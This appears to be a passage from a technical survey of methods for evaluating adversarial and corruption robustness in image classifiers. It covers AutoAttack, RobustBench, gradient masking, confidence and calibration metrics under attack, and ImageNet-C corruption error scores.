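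Carlini concluded that readers should disregard DEEPSEC's main results except as evidence about how well attacks transfer between networks. The exception is fair because replaying the examples did measure transfer, although DEEPSEC mislabelled it. DEEPSEC had called all the defences "more or less" effective, but most had 0% robust accuracy against the best attacks known at the time.

The draft also discusses attacks that have no budget and look for the smallest change that causes an error. Such an attack should always succeed eventually, because it can change the image into a picture of something else if it has to. Its success rate therefore means little, and the useful result is the size of the change. The same problem appears after DEEPSEC in the tables by Liu and colleagues, where the boundary attack, which is of this kind, reduces all five CIFAR-10 networks to 0.0% accuracy, including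 one that keeps 50.3% under AutoAttack. The most likely explanation is that the boundary attack ran without the budget.

The same question arises in the adversarial-training paper by Wei and colleagues. Their best ResNet-18 scores 70.47% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack but 55.25% under a ten-step version of the Carlini–Wagner attack. That attack also minimises the change, and its listed settings include no budget. If its images stayed within the budget of 0.5, robust accuracy is at most 55.25%, and AutoAttack overestimated it by at least 15 points. If some images exceeded the budget, 55.25% is not the accuracy at that budget.

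### AutoAttack

Carlini's complaints are hard for evaluators to address in practice, because tuning an attack well takes skill, and the person who tunes it is often the person whose defence is being tested. AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein (2020) introduced in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, needs no tuning. They first asked why ordinary PGD sometimes fails, and found two main causes.

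One weakness of projected gradient descent (PGD) is its fixed step size. Large steps overshoot and small ones get stuck, so the loss stops rising after a few iterations whatever step size the evaluator chooses. Auto-PGD (APGD) instead adjusts the step size during the attack, starting at twice the perturbation budget. At set checkpoints, it halves the step size and restarts from the best image found so far if fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss or if the best loss has stopped improving.

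The other cause is the loss. PGD normally uses the cross-entropy loss, −log p_y, where p_y is the confidence in the true class. Its gradient with respect to the image is

(p_y − 1)∇z_y + Σ pᵢ∇zᵢ (summing over the wrong classes i)

When the network is almost certain, p_y is close to 1 and every other pᵢ is close to 0, so all the terms are nearly 0. Multiplying the network's logits by 200 doesn't change the label of any image, so the network is exactly as robust as before. But in the earlier example, with logits of 2.0 for "cat", 1.0 for "dog" and 0.1 for "fox", the confidence in "cat" becomes so close to 1 that 32-bit arithmetic rounds it to exactly 1 and the others to 0. The gradient is then zero, and PGD has no direction to move in.

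Croce and Hein found a published CIFAR-10 defence in roughly this state. Almost all entries of its gradient were zero, and simply dividing its logits by a constant let PGD find far more adversarial examples. They therefore designed a loss that ignores the scale of the logits, the difference of logits ratio:

DLR = −(z_y − largest wrong logit) / (largest logit − third-largest logit)

For the cat image this gives −(2.0 − 1.0)/(2.0 − 0.1) = −0.53, with or without the factor of 200. For the perturbed logits of 1.4, 1.6 and 0.1 it gives +0.13. A positive value means the predicted label is wrong.

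AutoAttack combines APGD with two older attacks that work differently:

| Component | How it searches | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy loss | Follows gradients away from the true class | 100 steps |
| APGD, targeted DLR loss | Follows gradients towards one wrong class at a time | 100 steps for each of 9 classes |
| FAB, targeted | Uses gradients to find the smallest change that reaches a wrong class | 100 steps for each of 9 classes |
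| Square Attack | Tries random square-shaped changes and keeps those that help; needs no gradients | 5,000 queries |

The four attacks run in sequence, each only on the images that survived the earlier ones. The final accuracy is therefore a per-image worst case, as in the ten-image example.

Croce and Hein re-tested more than 50 networks from 35 papers. AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper in all but two cases, and for 13 networks the drop was more than ten percentage points. Much of AutoAttack's added strength comes from two changes to PGD: it replaces the standard algorithm with APGD and the cross-entropy loss with the DLR loss. Across 43 networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks, average robust accuracy was 54.84% under the strongest standard setting of PGD with cross-entropy and 48.53% under APGD with the DLR loss.

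### RobustBench

RobustBench turned AutoAttack into a fixed protocol. Perturbations are limited to 8/255 in ℓ∞ or 0.5 in ℓ2 for CIFAR-10, and to 4/255 in ℓ∞ for ImageNet, where the evaluation uses a fixed sample of 5,000 images. Croce and colleagues run the evaluation themselves instead of relying on the defence's inventors. They also exclude three kinds of network that tend to defeat standard attacks without being more robust: those whose gradients are zero, those that make random choices while classifying, and those that solve an optimisation problem for every input. These restrictions make the scores comparable, but they also keep several popular kinds of defence off the leaderboard.

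Anyone may submit a stronger attack, and the leaderboard ranks networks by the lowest accuracy that any attack has produced. These are some of the CIFAR-10 entries at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, as of April 2026:

| Network | Clean accuracy | Under AutoAttack | Best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top entry (WideResNet-94-16) | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| Top entry with MeanSparse added | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
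| Stable Neural ODE | 93.73% | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| PGD adversarial training, 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% | 44.04% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 79.28% | 18.50% | 7.40% |
| Standard training | 94.78% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Robust accuracy has risen by almost 30 percentage points since 2018. The leading model used 300 million extra synthetic training images to reach this level. Changes of at most 8/255 per colour value still make it misclassify about one in five images that it would otherwise classify correctly.

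MeanSparse, which adds a component that removes small variations from a network's internal signals, would have ranked first if tested with AutoAttack alone. An attack that replaced this component with a smooth approximation when computing gradients reduced accuracy to 73.10%, slightly below that of the same network without the component. So the apparent improvement of 1.57 points came from making successful attacks harder for AutoAttack to find. Talluri cites a newer attack that beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defences. AutoAttack is best understood as a minimum test, as Croce and Hein describe it.

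### Gradient masking

MeanSparse, the rescaled logits and several other cases above are forms of gradient masking, in which a network's gradients mislead an attack and make the network look more robust than it is. Rounding pixel values masks gradients because the output then stays constant under tiny changes to the input and jumps under larger ones. Randomness can also mask them, since the gradient from one run may not apply to the next. Masking is sometimes unintentional. Talluri reports that TRADES, a widely used training method, can mask gradients under some settings.

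The clearest sign of a problem with the gradients is a black-box attack that beats the white-box ones, because a white-box attacker knows everything a black-box attacker knows and more. On the k-Winners-Take-All network, Square Attack lowered accuracy by more than ten percentage points after all three gradient-based attacks had finished. Croce and colleagues then ran Square Attack with 30 random starts instead of one, and accuracy fell from 18.50% to 7.40%. The original paper had reported 52.4%. AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points.

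Transfer attacks can expose masking in the same way. The Stable Neural ODE defence builds on an existing robust network. Its accuracy was 71.28% under AutoAttack, which had full access to the defence. Adversarial examples transferred from the older network helped reduce that to 64.20%.

Other signs take only a few extra runs to check. If accuracy stays level or rises as the budget grows, or the attack cannot reach 100% success with an unlimited budget, this suggests that the attack is failing. Many exact zeros in the gradient are also suspicious, as is a network on which PGD works best with very large steps. Croce and Hein found that APGD did worse than ordinary PGD mainly on networks with masked gradients, where a step of twice the budget worked best.

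A programming error can mask gradients, just as a defence can. The inventors of the SABRE defence reported that it cut the success rate of the best attacks on CIFAR-10 from 29% to 11% at 8/255. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) traced this result to a bug in the evaluation code, and fixing one line brought robust accuracy to 0%. SABRE's inventors responded by adding a new component, but that version had another bug, and changing one more line took robust accuracy below the baseline's. Passing all the usual checks would not have proved SABRE robust, because those checks can reveal masking but cannot rule it out.

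### How far attacks fall short

Every attack gives an upper bound, so it would help to know how loose that bound usually is. AttackBench, which Cinà and colleagues summarise in their 2025 paper, tests attacks instead of defences. It covers 102 attacks on nine CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, and limits every attack to the same number of passes through the network.

For each attack, AttackBench plots the accuracy that remains as the budget grows. It then combines the results into a single curve showing the lowest accuracy that any of the attacks reached at each budget. An attack's optimality score depends on the area between its curve and this lowest one, and a score of 100% means the two coincide. The attack's overall score is the average of its scores across networks.

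Only a few attacks, including APGD, were consistently close to the best known curve. More worryingly, different versions of the same attack gave very different results. On CIFAR-10, APGD scored 90.9% in the AdvLib software library and 26% in another library, ART. Cinà and colleagues attribute such gaps to details like the number of restarts or the choice of loss. Someone who runs APGD from the wrong library could therefore report a much higher robust accuracy than the network has, even though APGD is one of the strongest attacks available.

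The benchmark cannot measure how far the best known curve lies above the true one. If all 102 attacks miss the same adversarial examples, an attack can score 100% and still overstate robustness. Only a certificate can bound this error, and certificates are loose for most of the networks at the top of the leaderboard.

### Sampling error

Even a perfect attack would measure robust accuracy on a sample of images. If the accuracy is p on n randomly chosen images, the standard error is

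√(p(1 − p)/n)

and about 95% of samples land within two standard errors of the value for all images of that kind. The top entry's 73.71% on 10,000 images comes with a margin of about 0.9 points either way. On the 5,000 ImageNet images the margin is at most 1.4 points.

Strong attacks are slow, which makes small samples tempting. AutoAttack took 11.8 hours on one graphics processor for a CIFAR-10 network with 62.82% robust accuracy. The tutorial for the RobustBench software uses 50 images to demonstrate a network with a listed robust accuracy of 59.53%. Fifty images are enough for a demonstration, but the margin of error is about 14 percentage points, so another 50 could easily give 48% or 72%.

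The attack's own randomness matters much less. When Croce and colleagues repeated AutoAttack with four random seeds on each of four networks, the standard deviation never exceeded 0.02 points.

Comparing two networks on the same images is more precise than their separate margins of error suggest, because images that are easy or hard for both cancel out. The top two entries differ by 0.61 points, or 61 images. If they disagree on d images in total, chance alone produces a gap of around √d, so a gap of 61 is unlikely to be due to chance if d is below about 970. That is plausible, since one network is a modified copy of the other, but d can't be calculated from the two published accuracies.

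Testing on more images reduces sampling error, but it doesn't correct the overestimate of robust accuracy that a weak attack produces. If an evaluator runs a broken version of PGD on a million images, the estimate will be very precise but still too high.

### What one figure leaves out

A robust accuracy of 73.71% at a perturbation budget of 8/255 doesn't measure accuracy at 4/255 or 16/255, so some evaluators test many budgets. It also doesn't measure robustness under other norms. Talluri reports a gap of 23.5 points between average and worst-case robustness when leading CIFAR-10 networks are tested against several kinds of perturbation instead of one.

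Robust accuracy also averages over classes. Croce and colleagues found that networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks did much worse on deer than they did overall. Networks with about the same robust accuracy, around 57%, also differed in how evenly their errors were spread across classes. A user who cares about one class needs the accuracy for that class, measured on enough images of it. CIFAR-10 has only 1,000 test images per class, so the margin of error for one class is up to three percentage points.

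The budget describes only one kind of attacker, who can change every pixel a little and feed the result directly to the network. Someone who puts a sticker on a road sign changes a few pixels a lot, and the camera angle, lighting and blur then also affect the image. Croce and colleagues say that a good score on their benchmark does not guarantee safety in real use.

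## Confidence on attacked inputs

Robust accuracy counts an error the same way whether the network made it with 51% or 99% confidence. But a system that passes doubtful images to a person would catch the first error and act on the second. Several measures therefore record the confidence a network assigns to the wrong and right classes after an attack.

### Averages over successful attacks

DEEPSEC scored attacks with three such averages, and Liu and colleagues adopted them as scores for networks. Write p(j | x′ᵢ) for the network's confidence in class j on the attacked image x′ᵢ, and m for the number of attacks that succeeded. The average confidence in the adversarial class (ACAC) is the mean confidence in the wrong label that the network gives:

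ACAC = (1/m) Σᵢ p(f(x′ᵢ) | x′ᵢ)

The average confidence in the true class (ACTC) is the mean confidence left in the right label on the same images:

ACTC = (1/m) Σᵢ p(yᵢ | x′ᵢ)

Noise tolerance estimation (NTE) is the lead of the wrong label over its closest rival. In DEEPSEC's version,

NTE = (1/m) Σᵢ [p(f(x′ᵢ) | x′ᵢ) − largest p(j | x′ᵢ) with j ≠ f(x′ᵢ)]

Suppose an attacked photograph of a dog has logits of 2 for "cat", 1 for "dog" and 0 for "fox". Softmax gives confidences of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. If this were the only successful attack, ACAC would be 0.665, ACTC 0.245 and NTE 0.420.

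The "tolerance" in the name refers to how well the attack withstands noise. If the network is much more confident in the wrong label than in any other, the image will probably still fool it after a little extra noise, so Liu and colleagues read a higher value as greater vulnerability.

Their printed formula doesn't fit that reading. It starts from f(xᵢ), the label of the clean image, instead of f(x′ᵢ):

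(1/m) Σᵢ [p(f(xᵢ) | x′ᵢ) − largest p(j | x′ᵢ) with j ≠ f(xᵢ)]

If the network labelled the clean image correctly, f(xᵢ) is the true class, and after a successful attack the network gives another class more confidence, so the result is always negative. For the dog it is 0.245 − 0.665 = −0.420. A more confident error would give a lower score, which by their reading would mean a less vulnerable network. On such images the formula adds no information beyond ACTC and ACAC, because it equals ACTC − ACAC. DEEPSEC's version can differ from ACAC − ACTC, because the class with the second-highest confidence may be another wrong class.

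The error may be only in the printed formula, as it apparently was with adversarial accuracy. Readers can use the sign of published NTE values to check which version was used. For successful attacks on images that were classified correctly before the attack, DEEPSEC's version gives positive values and the printed one gives negative values.

None of these averages includes the confidence before the attack. An ACTC of 0.245 could follow a fall from 0.95 or from 0.35. The paired drop in true-class probability does include it:

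dᵢ = p(yᵢ | xᵢ) − p(yᵢ | x′ᵢ)

The measure is also defined for every image, including those on which the attack failed. Wei and colleagues average it over the images that the network still classifies correctly, which shows how much confidence the network lost without making an error.

### Different networks, different images

ACAC, ACTC and NTE cover only successful attacks, so they score a fragile network and a robust one on different images. Suppose an attack fools network A on 90 images and network B on only 10 of those 90. On the 10 images where both fail, the mean confidence in the wrong label is 0.90 for A and 0.80 for B. On the other 80, A's mean is 0.60. ACAC is then 0.63 for A and 0.80 for B, so B looks worse even though it makes far fewer errors and is less confident in the errors that both make.

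A better defence can raise ACAC by removing the mild errors and leaving the severe ones. ACAC is also undefined for a perfectly robust network, because m is zero. Comparing networks only on images that fool both avoids the first problem, but it discards the images on which they differ most. The mean true-class probability over all attacked images has the same denominator for every network.

### Where the attack stops

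Confidence in an error also depends on the attack's objective. Some attacks search for the smallest change that causes an error, so they stop just across the decision boundary, where the wrong label is only slightly more probable than the next most probable one. If two classes hold almost all the probability there, ACAC will be close to 0.5. PGD instead keeps raising the loss until it runs out of steps, so it usually makes the wrong label much more probable than any other.

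The Carlini–Wagner attack has a parameter, κ, that lets the evaluator set how far the wrong logit should exceed the true one. With κ = 0, the attack only has to reach the decision boundary. If all but two classes have negligible probability, a lead of 1 gives a confidence of 0.73 in the wrong label, and a lead of 5 gives 0.993. If the budget allows it, an evaluator can therefore produce almost any ACAC above one half without changing the network.

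Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, measured how confidence changes with the attack budget. They ran ten-step PGD on 14 CIFAR-10 networks and compared the highest class confidence on clean and attacked images using the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen clean image scores higher than a randomly chosen attacked one (0.5 is chance level). The AUROC was 0.370 at an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255, 0.105 at 4/255 and 0.023 at 8/255, so at the largest budget the networks were almost always more confident on the attacked image.

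ACAC values from different attacks or budgets are therefore not comparable. Faulty attack code affects them too, so Carlini's reasons for doubting DEEPSEC's success rates also apply to its published confidence scores.

### Rescaling the logits

Dividing every logit by the same positive number, called the temperature T, changes confidence but never the label. The attacked dog shows how much the scores can change, with NTE in DEEPSEC's version and calculated before rounding:

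| Temperature | Logits after division | ACAC | ACTC | NTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4, 2, 0 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 2, 1, 0 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 1, 0.5, 0 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.20 |

All three rows describe the same error on the same image. The network in the last row looks less vulnerable on every score, but exactly the same perturbations fool it.

Rescaling is also routine. Temperature scaling is a standard way to bring a trained network's confidence into line with its accuracy: engineers choose the T that best fits a set of held-out images. Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026), in *LiST*, show why this cannot make a network more robust. They study networks with a known Lipschitz constant L, which means that changing the image by some ℓ2 distance moves the logits by at most L times that distance. If the true class leads by a margin M, no perturbation smaller than

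M / (√2 · L)

can change the label. Dividing the logits by T divides both M and L by T, which cancels out. With M = 1 and L = 2 the guaranteed distance is 0.35, and with M = 0.5 and L = 1 it is still 0.35.

The temperature can nevertheless change which adversarial examples a gradient attack finds, as in the earlier case of logits multiplied by 200. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes the same problem in trained models, including some adversarially trained ones. Ordinary temperature scaling before the attack greatly reduced the measured robustness of overconfident models. It worked less well for models made artificially underconfident. The paper suggests this is because their logits must grow, which restricts T to the narrow range between 0 and 1, whereas an overconfident model can use any value above 1.

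An image that fools the rescaled network also fools the original, so a large fall in accuracy after rescaling means that the first attack was too weak.

### Accepted errors and rejection thresholds

Rescaling doesn't change the network's label, but it matters when a system acts on confidence. Suppose a system accepts a label if the network's confidence is at least 0.8 and otherwise sends the image to a person. It would accept the attacked dog as a "cat" at a temperature of 0.5 but send the image to a person at 1 or 2.

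Wei and colleagues use such a threshold to separate two kinds of harm. In an accepted error, the system acts on a wrong label. In a lost acceptance, which accuracy does not measure, the label stays right but its confidence falls below the threshold, so someone has to check an image that the system used to handle alone.

They also show that counts of right and wrong labels are not enough to tell how each harm arose. In their example, two images belong to the same class and there is only one other class to confuse it with. The clean images have true-class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, the perturbed ones have 0.6 and 0.2, and the threshold is 0.8. The data could match up in two ways:

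| Clean to perturbed | Lost acceptances | Accepted correct labels that became accepted errors | Mean drop where the label stays right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to 0.6, and 0.6 to 0.2 | 1 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 0.9 to 0.2, and 0.6 to 0.6 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Both versions have one retained correct answer and one harmful flip, so even the five paired counts are identical. Each version also has one accepted error, which an evaluator can count from the perturbed predictions alone. To find out whether that error replaced a correct answer that the system had accepted, the evaluator needs the confidence for each matched pair.

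Setting a separate threshold for each network also partly corrects for arbitrary logit scales. Wei and colleagues choose each threshold so that the network accepts 80% of clean development images. Sharpening all of a network's confidences then raises its threshold too, so the comparison depends mainly on how each network ranks its images. A fixed cut-off of 0.8 would favour networks with smaller logits, because they would accept fewer images and therefore fewer errors.

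### Calibration under attack

A network is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 70% of the labels given with 70% confidence are correct. The usual score is the expected calibration error (ECE). An evaluator sorts predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of images:

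ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Suppose a network labels 100 clean images with 90% confidence and gets 90 right. Its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0. An attack then cuts the number of correct labels to 60. The ECE rises to 0.30 if confidence stays at 90%, but remains 0 if confidence falls to 60%. Accuracy is 60% in both cases, but the drop in confidence in the second case is a sign to the user that something is wrong.

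Many networks give no such warning. Lu, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP*, studied CLIP, which classifies images by matching them with written descriptions of the classes. On CIFAR-10, with an attack budget of only 1/255, CLIP was often less uncertain about attacked images than about clean ones. They found the same pattern on several other image collections.

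Part of Lu and colleagues' uncertainty measure uses the overall level of the logits, which softmax discards. They take the exponential of each adjusted logit as an amount of evidence and calculate C / (α₀ + C), where C is the number of classes and α₀ is the total evidence. For logits of 2, 1 and 0, the result is 0.21. Adding 1 to every logit leaves the softmax confidences unchanged but lowers this uncertainty to 0.09. They then fine-tuned CLIP to match the whole pattern of evidence between clean and attacked images, instead of only pulling attacked images towards the right class. In the fine-tuned network, uncertainty was again higher for attacked images than for clean ones.

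An attacker can also change a classifier's confidence without changing the predicted labels. *The Confidence Trap* (2026) develops such attacks for networks that classify the nodes of a graph, and cites an earlier algorithm that disrupts all the main methods of estimating uncertainty without changing any prediction. Robust accuracy does not reflect these attacks because it measures only whether the labels are correct. ACAC, ACTC and NTE also exclude them because they average only over attacks that cause errors. The paired drop and the count of lost acceptances would both show the effect.

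*CalCErt* (2026) tries to bound how miscalibrated a medical image classifier can become under attack. It estimates how quickly confidence can change around each image, uses this to bound the worst-case change within an ℓ2 budget, and adds a statistical margin for the finite number of test images. This gives an upper bound on miscalibration for each confidence bin without retraining the classifier, but the bound is only as reliable as the estimated rates of change.

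### Are adversarially trained networks less overconfident?

The largest comparison, *Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues, 2022), supports the idea. It covers 71 robust networks from the RobustBench leaderboard and an ordinary counterpart trained for each architecture. It defines overconfidence as the mean confidence on wrong predictions. On attacked images, this equals ACAC if every misclassified image counts as a successful attack.

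The ordinary CIFAR-10 networks were highly confident both when they were right and when they were wrong. Under PGD, they were more confident in their wrong labels than in their right ones. The robust networks were less confident overall, and their confidence was a better indicator of whether a label was correct.

Grabinski and colleagues also report that mean ECE on clean CIFAR-10 images was 0.67 for the ordinary networks and 0.19 for the robust ones. These numbers can't be ordinary ECE. If a network is overconfident in every bin, its ECE equals its mean confidence minus its accuracy, so at 95% accuracy it cannot exceed 0.05. The figure for ordinary networks also barely changed under PGD, at 0.68, although PGD removes most of their accuracy. Their general definition of ECE may explain these figures. It raises the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin to a power before averaging,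 and a high power would make the score depend almost entirely on the worst bin. The results for confidence on errors are better evidence than the ECE figures.

Adversarial training may not explain the whole difference, because some of the robust networks had extra training data and the ordinary ones had none. Architecture also affected confidence. Two unusual designs had low confidence with or without adversarial training, and this did not make them better calibrated. Grabinski and colleagues found that robust networks were not always better calibrated on clean images. When the researchers used confidence to reject errors, the robust networks did well on attacks similar to those in their training but about as badly as ordinary networks on unfamiliar attacks.

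Liu and colleagues judged two kinds of adversarial training less favourably, finding that the trained networks still had high confidence in the adversarial class and low confidence in the true one, much like undefended networks. They tested far fewer networks, and their scores have the selection problem described above, but their result is still a reason not to assume that every adversarially trained network makes low-confidence errors.

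*A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) attacked an adversarially trained model by targeting the entropy (spread) of its output probabilities instead of its predicted label. The model performed poorly even though it had seemed robust to standard attacks, and the paper attributes this to weak calibration. Training against attacks on the label evidently did not protect the model against attacks on entropy.

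Chiron and colleagues found the opposite problem, underconfidence, in networks whose robustness comes from a limit on the Lipschitz constant, L. A tight limit stops confidence from changing sharply between nearby images, so it stays low even where the right answer is clear. In one experiment, the logits of a network with L = 1 had to be multiplied by about 1.85 to calibrate it. Networks trained with L near 32 were calibrated without correction, but a higher L generally means less robustness. After each pass through the data, their training method tightens the limit if the network is overconfident and relaxes it if the network is underconfident.

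Low confidence on errors may therefore mean either that the network's confidence drops on hard images or that it is low on all images. Reporting confidence on correct predictions as well would distinguish the two cases.

High confidence in the right class isn't conclusive evidence of robustness either. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines a form of adversarial training that also perturbs images to make the network more confident in the true class. As these perturbations grew stronger, maps of which image regions influence the output shifted from the object to the background, though such maps are only indirect evidence of what a network relies on. Removing the background from ImageNet photographs reduced accuracy for many classes but had little effect or even helped for others, so the background can help or mislead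 a classifier.

A network's calibration on clean images is somewhat related to how easily those images can be attacked. *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness* (2020) grouped clean images by how easily an attack could change their labels. Networks tended to be overconfident on the easily attacked images, while ECE was close to 0 on the images that were hardest to attack. The trend generally held on ImageNet, except that calibration was relatively good on the most easily attacked images.

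### Using confidence to choose what to test

Confidence can also help predict which images will fail a test before it is run. Wei and colleagues tried this with photographs that were displayed on a screen or printed, then rephotographed under many camera and lighting conditions. Such tests are expensive, so it would help to know which images to recapture first.

They took the ImageNet images that a network classified correctly and applied 18 synthetic corruptions to each, nine types at two strengths. The mean true-class probability over the 18 versions became the image's score, and a low score meant high risk. Then they measured what share of all the failures under real recapture came from the riskiest 20% of images. A random 20% would contain about 20% of them. These are the averages over 44 classifiers under mild conditions:

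| Ranking by | Failures found, screen | Failures found, print |
|---|---|---|
| Mean true-class probability under corruption | 67% | 45% |
| Mean over 18 geometric and brightness changes | 60% | 37% |
| Confidence on the clean image | 58% | 36% |

The corruption scores therefore identified nine percentage points more of the failures than clean confidence did. The gain depended on using each image's own score. When Wei and colleagues swapped scores between images of the same class, the AUROC for predicting failures fell from about 0.85 to 0.55 for screens and from 0.80 to 0.58 for prints.

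The drop in confidence usually predicted failures less well than the remaining confidence, with an AUROC lower by 0.086 for screens and 0.020 for prints. The drop reflects sensitivity but doesn't account for how much confidence is left. For example, an image that falls from 0.99 to 0.70 has a larger drop than one that falls from 0.55 to 0.45, but the second is closer to an error. For prints, however, the drop found more failures when the budget covered only 10% of the images.

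Under the most extreme print conditions, the corruption score had an AUROC of 0.512, barely better than chance. Most images failed under those conditions anyway, so choosing among them could have helped little. The recapture budget also doesn't count the 18 extra predictions per image, though these take much less effort than photographing prints. Since neither the corruptions nor the recaptures came from an attacker, the experiment doesn't show that the same ranking would predict adversarial failures.

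### Does consistency add anything to confidence?

Kalita and Singh put a similar idea to a harder test. They apply six mild changes to each image: a two-degree rotation, slight increases in brightness and contrast, faint noise, a small blur and JPEG compression. Label stability is the share of the six that leave the label unchanged. Confidence deviation is the mean absolute change in the highest class probability. Their consistency score gives the two equal weight:

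consistency = ½ · stability + ½ · (1 − deviation)

If five of the six changes keep the label and confidence moves by 0.10 on average, the score is ½ · 0.83 + ½ · 0.90 = 0.87. A weakness of the definition is that the deviation is zero if the label switches from "cat" at 0.70 to "dog" at 0.70.

On clean images, the score was worse at separating right from wrong predictions than ordinary confidence, the highest class probability. For 16 combinations of network and dataset, its AUROC was 0.819, against 0.876 for confidence, and it took 8 to 15 times as long to compute. Among predictions with at least 90% confidence, label stability alone was no better than chance.

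This is because the label changes only if another logit overtakes the leading one. If a perturbation moves the logits by an ℓ2 distance D, the lead can shrink by at most √2 · D, so a lead of 3 is safe unless the logits move by at least 2.12. Consistency could add information only if, among images with equal leads, the logits moved by different amounts for right and wrong predictions. On clean data, these amounts hardly differed. Within groups of images with similar leads, the amount of movement predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.515.

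The consistency score is more useful when something has distorted the confidence itself. On CIFAR-10 images with added noise, where the networks were badly overconfident, it beat the logit lead by 0.05 to 0.11 in AUROC. Blurring removes some of the noise, so a label that changes after blurring probably depended on the noise. But a combined detector kept most of this advantage only if its training included labelled examples of similar noise. A detector trained on clean images gained only 0.009.

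Attacks distort confidence even more. Kalita and Singh predicted before the experiment that consistency would help there, and it did:

| PGD budget | AUROC of confidence | AUROC of consistency | AUROC of movement in the last hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 0.37 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| 4/255 | 0.11 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| 8/255 | 0.02 | 0.73 | 0.89 |

The last column shows how far the same six changes move the network's internal representation of the image. This measure detected attacks better than consistency at every budget, so the outputs alone leave out some information that is useful for detecting attacks.

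As with the constant classifier, high consistency does not guarantee correct predictions. On retinal scans, a network with 63% accuracy had a mean consistency of 0.93. It recognised only 12% of the scans from one rare class, and its wrong answers for that class were as stable as its other predictions. Another network, barely trained, was right 79% of the time with a mean confidence of 0.26. Its confidences were so close to uniform that they could hardly change, and its consistency score was 0.945.

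PGD in the detection test took no account of the consistency check, which made the attacks easier to catch. Kalita and Singh therefore gave the attacker a second goal, to keep the new label and its confidence stable under the six changes, and varied the weight on that goal for four of the networks:

| Budget | Weight on stability | Attacks that succeed | AUROC of consistency for detecting attacks |
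|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 0 | 98% | 0.81 |
| 4/255 | 1 | 70% | 0.67 |
| 4/255 | 5 | 6% | 0.09 |
| 8/255 | 0 | 100% | 0.76 |
| 8/255 | 1 | 86% | 0.67 |
| 8/255 | 5 | 9% | 0.05 |

With the highest weight, attacked images were more stable than clean ones, but few of the attacks still caused an error. Kalita and Singh conclude that an attacker can rarely achieve both stability and an error. The middle setting is less reassuring, because at 8/255 the attack still succeeded 86% of the time, while detection had already become much less reliable. Kalita and Singh tried only this one way of combining the two goals, and a better attack could do more damage.

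## Error rates under noise, blur and other corruptions

In everyday use, fog and camera shake affect a network's inputs far more often than attacks like PGD, which choose a perturbation to fool one particular network. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) built two test collections for such everyday changes, ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P, in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. Liu and colleagues took their three corruption metrics from that paper.

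### ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P

ImageNet-C applies 15 types of corruption to ImageNet's validation images. Each type comes at five levels of severity, so each image has 75 corrupted versions.

| Group | Types |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse |
| Blur | defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom |
| Weather | snow, frost, fog, brightness |
| Digital | contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG compression |

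A program generates all the corruptions with some random variation, so no two images have the same fog. Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on these corruptions, because the benchmark is meant to test networks on changes they have not seen. They provide four extra corruptions for tuning, including speckle noise and spatter on the lens.

ImageNet-P tests much smaller changes. It turns each photograph into sequences of more than 30 frames, using ten types of perturbation. In most sequences, each frame is a slightly altered copy of the previous one, for example shifted sideways by one pixel. In the noise sequences, the first frame is the clean photograph and every later frame is that same photograph with a little noise added.

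### Corruption error and its baseline

Let E(s, c) be a network's error rate on corruption c at severity s. The corruption error (CE) adds up the errors at the five severities and divides by the same sum for AlexNet, an image network from 2012:

CE(c) = Σₛ E(s, c) / Σₛ E_AlexNet(s, c)

The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average over the 15 types. AlexNet therefore scores 100%, and a lower score is better. The relative corruption error first subtracts each network's error rate on clean images:

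Relative CE(c) = Σₛ [E(s, c) − E(clean)] / Σₛ [E_AlexNet(s, c) − E_AlexNet(clean)]

Its average over the 15 types is the relative mCE.

Dividing by AlexNet's errors adjusts for the difficulty of each corruption type. AlexNet misclassifies 88.6% of images with Gaussian noise but only 56.5% of images with altered brightness. The baseline also determines how much each type counts toward the mean corruption error (mCE), although Hendrycks and Dietterich write that "any baseline will do". With AlexNet as the baseline, one additional percentage point of error on brightness raises the mCE 1.57 times as much as one on Gaussian noise.

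Mean corruption error (mCE) divides a network's error rate on each corruption type by AlexNet's before averaging, which can reverse a ranking. Suppose a test has only two types, noise and altered brightness. Network X misclassifies 60% of the noisy images and 30% of the brightness-altered ones, and network Y misclassifies 50% and 39%. Y has the lower average error rate, 44.5% against 45%, but X has the lower mCE, 60.4% against 62.7%. X does better on altered brightness, where AlexNet's error rate is lower, so each percentage point there changes the mCE more.

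### Lower error or smaller decline?

The two corruption scores can also rank networks differently. Suppose network A errs on 10% of clean images and 30% of corrupted ones, network B on 25% and 40%, and the baseline on 40% and 80%.

| Network | Clean error | Corrupted error | Corruption error | Relative corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 30% | 30/80 = 37.5% | 20/40 = 50% |
| B | 25% | 40% | 40/80 = 50% | 15/40 = 37.5% |

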